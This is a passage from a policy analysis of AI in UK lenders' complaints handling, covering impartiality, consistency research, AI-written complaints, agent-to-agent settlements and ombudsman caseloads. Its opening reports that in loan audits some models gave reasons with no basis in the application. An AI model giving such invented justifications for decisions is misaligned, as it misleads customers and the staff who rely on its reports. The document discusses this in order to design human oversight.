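The duty to explain is difficult because a language model can write a clear, sympathetic letter in support of almost any decision, including a wrong one. In the loan audits, some models gave reasons that had no basis in the application. A complaints system could make the same mistake, so the lender should record the findings that led to the decision before drafting the letter.

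### Can a system be impartial about its own decision?

An impartial investigator is as ready to accept evidence against the original decision as evidence for it. Software may do better than staff in one respect, because it has no loyalty to colleagues in collections and no worry about embarrassing a manager. But if a model misread "off sick and will pay when I can" as a firm promise to pay when the original decision was made, it will probably misread it the same way when reviewing the complaint, even with no motive to defend that decision.

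Using a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each model misreads 5% of messages. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about one message in 400. If the second model repeats four-fifths of the first's mistakes, both will be wrong about one in 25. The overlap may be large if the models come from the same supplier, and larger still if the second is given the first model's label instead of the customer's words.

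The lender's instructions can also bias an investigation. A target of keeping average redress below £100 gives an AI agent or a human handler a reason to undervalue large claims. A lender that wants an impartial investigation should therefore not set such a target for either.

DISP requires impartiality but does not explain how a firm should achieve it when software made the contested decision. The safest reading is that a system should not reject a complaint about its own decision, and that a person should decide from the original messages and recordings. That person may still defer to a software-drafted finding, so it would be better for them to read the evidence first.

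A lender can test its system and its handlers on old complaints in which the ombudsman overturned the lender's decision. If they reject most of those complaints again, they have not learned from the ombudsman. Guidance in the FCA's *DISP 1* (2019) suggests passing the ombudsman's decisions back to the staff who handled the complaints, and using patterns in those decisions for training. A firm that replaces some of those staff with software needs an equivalent way to correct the software.

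### Same facts, different remedy

The duty to be consistent is a particular problem for language models. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested their consistency with complaints about American financial firms. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles suggesting different ages, education levels, social positions and places, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

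Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies. In the main test, on 1,000 complaints, none of these gaps in monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. A larger problem was that, between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, the systems awarded money for one version of a complaint but not for the same complaint written in another style.

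The systems responded much more strongly to relevant facts than to style. Some rewrites changed the facts. One AI auditor flagged material changes in 3.3% of the rewrites it checked, and another in 11.7%, but the inconsistency persisted among rewrites that neither had flagged. Two of the systems were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. They were also told that only 2.6% of past complaints had led to monetary relief, so the rates might differ under another lender's instructions.

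Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps between education and social status groups by around 90%, but did not make its decisions on individual complaints more stable. A lender that compared only group averages could conclude that its system was fair even though some customers' remedies still depended on how they worded their complaints.

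### Complaints that AI helps to write

Human decisions also seem to depend on how well a complaint is written. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from March 2015 to March 2024. It counted a complaint as AI-written only if detection software gave it a score of at least 99%. The share of AI-written complaints rose from almost nothing before the release of ChatGPT to 9.8% by the end of the period.

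After that release, firms gave monetary or other relief in 49.3% of the complaints that were probably AI-written and 39.9% of those probably written by people. The two groups of customers may have differed in other ways. To account for this, the researchers used how many households in each customer's area had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use, and the researchers assumed that neither affected a firm's decision in any other way. On that assumption, using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

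The assumption cannot be proven, but it passed one check. Before ChatGPT, neither fact about an area predicted whether its residents got relief. But AI may have encouraged people to complain who would otherwise have stayed silent, and their cases may have been different.

Three experiments with 1,010 people avoided that difficulty by comparing the same complaints with and without ChatGPT's edits. Participants rated how likely they would be to offer compensation on a seven-point scale. Editing raised the average by about 0.3 points, both among the general public and among people who had worked in finance. When the edited and original complaints were equally long, the increase was 0.17 points. These are small effects on hypothetical decisions, but they suggest that good writing still has an advantage when a person judges the complaint.

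AI can reduce that disadvantage for people who find it hard to write. Its early use was concentrated in areas where more residents spoke another language at home. Shin and colleagues suggest building writing help into official complaint forms and checking whether firms treat complaints with similar facts alike. A lender could also ask every customer a few plain questions about what happened, when, and what would put it right, so that the decision depends less on how well they tell the story.

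The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review that AI helped some complainants organise their case or overcome a language barrier, but that other submissions were very long, incoherent or based on invented laws and decisions. It estimated from a small sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. It also said that some professional representatives had answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing several inaccuracies.

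Such complaints were also slowing firms' responses, although the ombudsman understood that the effect on their operations was not yet significant. Mills reached a similar view and warned that low-effort automated complaints could make genuine harm harder to find. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports that Australia's complaints body received over 30,000 new cases between January and March 2026, 23% more than a year earlier. The body said AI-written complaints could slow it down with irrelevant material, but did not attribute the rise to AI.

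AI may also discourage complaints. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports that research by the Legal Ombudsman, which deals with complaints about lawyers, found AI more likely to influence people against complaining than towards it. This saves everyone time when the grievance is weak, but if a chatbot talks a borrower out of a good complaint, the lender may never learn about its mistake.

A lender that uses software to filter out long or angry complaints could delay help for people in distress. The Financial Ombudsman Service issued 134 final warnings about customers' behaviour in 2024/25, and nearly half concerned complaints from people it had identified as vulnerable, according to its *Modernising the Redress System* (2026). It would be safer for software to summarise a 60-page complaint for a handler, with links to the original passages, than to mark the complaint as unreasonable.

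### When agents complain to agents

Customers had trouble with bank chatbots before AI agents arrived. Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023) appeared as American banks were moving from simple rule-based bots to language models, which Wells Fargo's assistant, Fargo, already used. Customers need a way to complain about a chatbot without going through it, and FCA guidance says firms should accept complaints by any reasonable means.

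Mills expects that customers' agents may in future raise problems directly with firms' agents, which could sort or resolve them before they become full complaints. This would be a clear improvement for a wrongly charged £12 late fee. The borrower's agent could report that the payment arrived on time, the lender's agent could check the date and refund the fee, and neither the borrower nor a handler would have to write a letter.

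But the lender might then fix thousands of such errors without recording a single complaint. If its agent refunded the same £12 fee 3,000 times, the refunds would be strong evidence of a billing fault, yet the complaints report might not include them. Under *PS25/19* (2025), the FCA is replacing five complaints returns with one. The single return should make firms easier to compare, but a lender would still need to count agent-to-agent refunds when it looks for the causes of errors.

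Agents could also settle a serious matter for too little. A borrower's agent might accept £50 for a wrongly registered default, and leave the default on her credit file, because it was told only to seek compensation. Mills says that agent-to-agent complaints would need reliable, auditable systems that can pass complex or sensitive cases to people. The ombudsman has asked for clear expectations on records and escalation to a person when a customer's agent deals with a firm's chatbot.

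It may also be unclear who is responsible when several companies' systems take part. Mills notes that a customer may not know whether the fault lies with the financial firm, the company that built the model, the platform or her own agent. A regulated firm is still responsible for AI it bought from another company, but the ombudsman cannot take a case about advice from an unregulated AI platform.

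### How much the ombudsman can catch

A British customer who disagrees with a lender's answer to a complaint can ask the ombudsman to review the case. The ombudsman says it uses AI to help its staff but that people still make its decisions. If software rejects a borrower's complaint, she can therefore still get a human decision by going to the ombudsman.

The ombudsman's caseload has fallen sharply since its recent peak, as the table shows.

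| Period | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| April 2024 to March 2025 | More than 305,000 |
| April to June 2025 | 68,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 47,300 |
| January to March 2026 | 53,000 |
| April to June 2026 | 53,600 |
| April to September 2026 | 110,500 |

The first figure comes from MoneyAge's *305,000 complaints sent to Financial Ombudsman Service last year* and the last from Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026). The others come from a February announcement by the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) and its *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27* (2026).

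Much of the fall reflects fewer disputes about car finance. Complaints about hire purchase for vehicles dropped from 76,200 in 2024/25 to 37,700 in 2025/26, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. Professional and other representatives also brought far fewer cases, with their share falling from 45% in April to June 2025 to 10% a year later, according to International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter* (2026).

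The totals therefore give little sign that AI has yet brought the British ombudsman many more cases, although it has made some of them longer. That could change, as the ombudsman expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28, almost a quarter above the annualised rate for April to September 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026).

In February 2026 the ombudsman said it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI. This is weak evidence that AI causes little harm, because customers usually complain about what happened to them and may not know that software was involved. The care worker complained that her lender had chased her while she was ill, and her email gave no reason to count it as a complaint about AI.

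The ombudsman also cannot correct a wrong rejection if the customer gives up. Of the more than 225,000 cases it resolved in 2024/25, customers withdrew or abandoned over 10% before receiving a first assessment. It plans a registration stage to make sure cases are ready to investigate, and began piloting it with fraud and scam cases in October 2026. In a survey, about a quarter of people said being asked for information earlier could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. A lender should therefore not treat the ombudsman as a substitute for its own human review.

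### Uphold alone, but never reject alone

One possible rule would let a system uphold a small complaint by itself but never reject one. This rule applies the same principle as in collections, where a system can safely have more freedom to help customers than to refuse them help.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 complaints a month, and its system can uphold 300 small ones within minutes. If each would have taken a handler two hours, the lender saves 600 hours, enough for handlers to spend about 50 extra minutes on each of the other 700. Customers with simple complaints get their money sooner, and a person considers every complaint that the lender might reject.

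The rule also makes inconsistency less harmful. If a system would refund a complaint worded one way but not another, the customer who used the wrong words waits for a handler instead of being rejected automatically. Wrongly upholding a small complaint usually costs the lender a modest sum. Complaints in which two customers have opposing interests, such as former partners with a joint loan, are an exception and should go to a person.

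Customers could exploit the rule. If a system refunded a £30 fee whenever someone said a letter had not arrived, people would soon share the wording, and an AI tool could write the complaint for them. Two hundred false claims a month would cost the lender £6,000. The lender could limit automatic refunds to two a year for each customer and send any further claim to a handler. It should not reject the third claim automatically, because a customer whose post often goes missing may have three genuine complaints.

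The lender has more ways to exploit it:

- It could offer £40 for a complaint worth £400 and call the complaint upheld.
- It could classify a complaint as a query, so that there is nothing to reject.
- It could keep asking for documents until the customer gives up.
- It could pay everyone who complains and leave the fault in place. If a billing error affects 2,000 customers and only 60 claim their £30, paying them costs £1,800, which may be much less than repairing the system.

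To prevent the first three, a person should approve any outcome that gives the customer less than she asked for, including a partial offer or closing the case because she has not replied. A person should also approve full payments if the records suggest a further loss that the customer has not noticed. The care worker's £150 would have needed approval because the arrears were still on her credit file. To prevent the fourth, the lender should include automatic refunds in its search for common faults, and compensate affected customers who never complained.

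The rule could also bias handlers. If they see only complaints that the system did not uphold, they may start to assume that those complaints are weak. To counter this, the lender could tell handlers that their queue includes a random 5% of the complaints the system would have upheld, without saying which ones. With 300 such complaints a month, that would add 15 cases. Handlers' decisions on these cases would also show whether the system pays too readily.

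### Matching tasks to autonomy levels

As in the collections table, the FCA's binding rules count as law and its guidance as the regulator's expectation.

| Task | Level | Oversight | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a complaint | 5, observer | Outcome monitoring, with regular checks on messages classed as queries. Doubtful messages count as complaints | Recognising complaints: regulator's expectation (UK). Checks and treatment of doubtful cases: inference |
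| Sort complaints | 4, approver | Review by exception when a message suggests vulnerability, distress or urgency | Automated sorting: increasingly common practice. Referral to a person: inference |
| Gather the facts | 2, collaborator | A handler can see the original messages and recordings and ask for more | Diligent investigation: law (UK). Joint work by system and handler: inference |
| Uphold a small complaint in full | 5, observer | Outcome monitoring, with a limit on automatic refunds and a random sample for handlers | Inference |
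| Reject a complaint or uphold only part of it | 3, consultant | The system recommends, and a handler decides after reading the evidence | Fair assessment and reasons for rejection: law (UK). Decision by a person: inference |
| Reject a complaint about the system's own decision | 1, operator | A person investigates and decides, using software only to gather records | Impartial investigation: law (UK). Decision by a person: inference |
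| Set redress beyond a small refund | 4, approver | Prior approval, after a check for further losses and errors on the credit file | Appropriate redress: law (UK). Prior approval: inference |
| Write the final response | 4, approver | Prior approval, except when the system has upheld a small complaint in full | Clear explanation and ombudsman details: law (UK). Prior approval: inference |
| Find causes across cases | 2, collaborator | Software groups complaints and automatic refunds, and staff investigate the cause and order repairs | Learning from ombudsman decisions: regulator's expectation (UK). Including refunds: inference |
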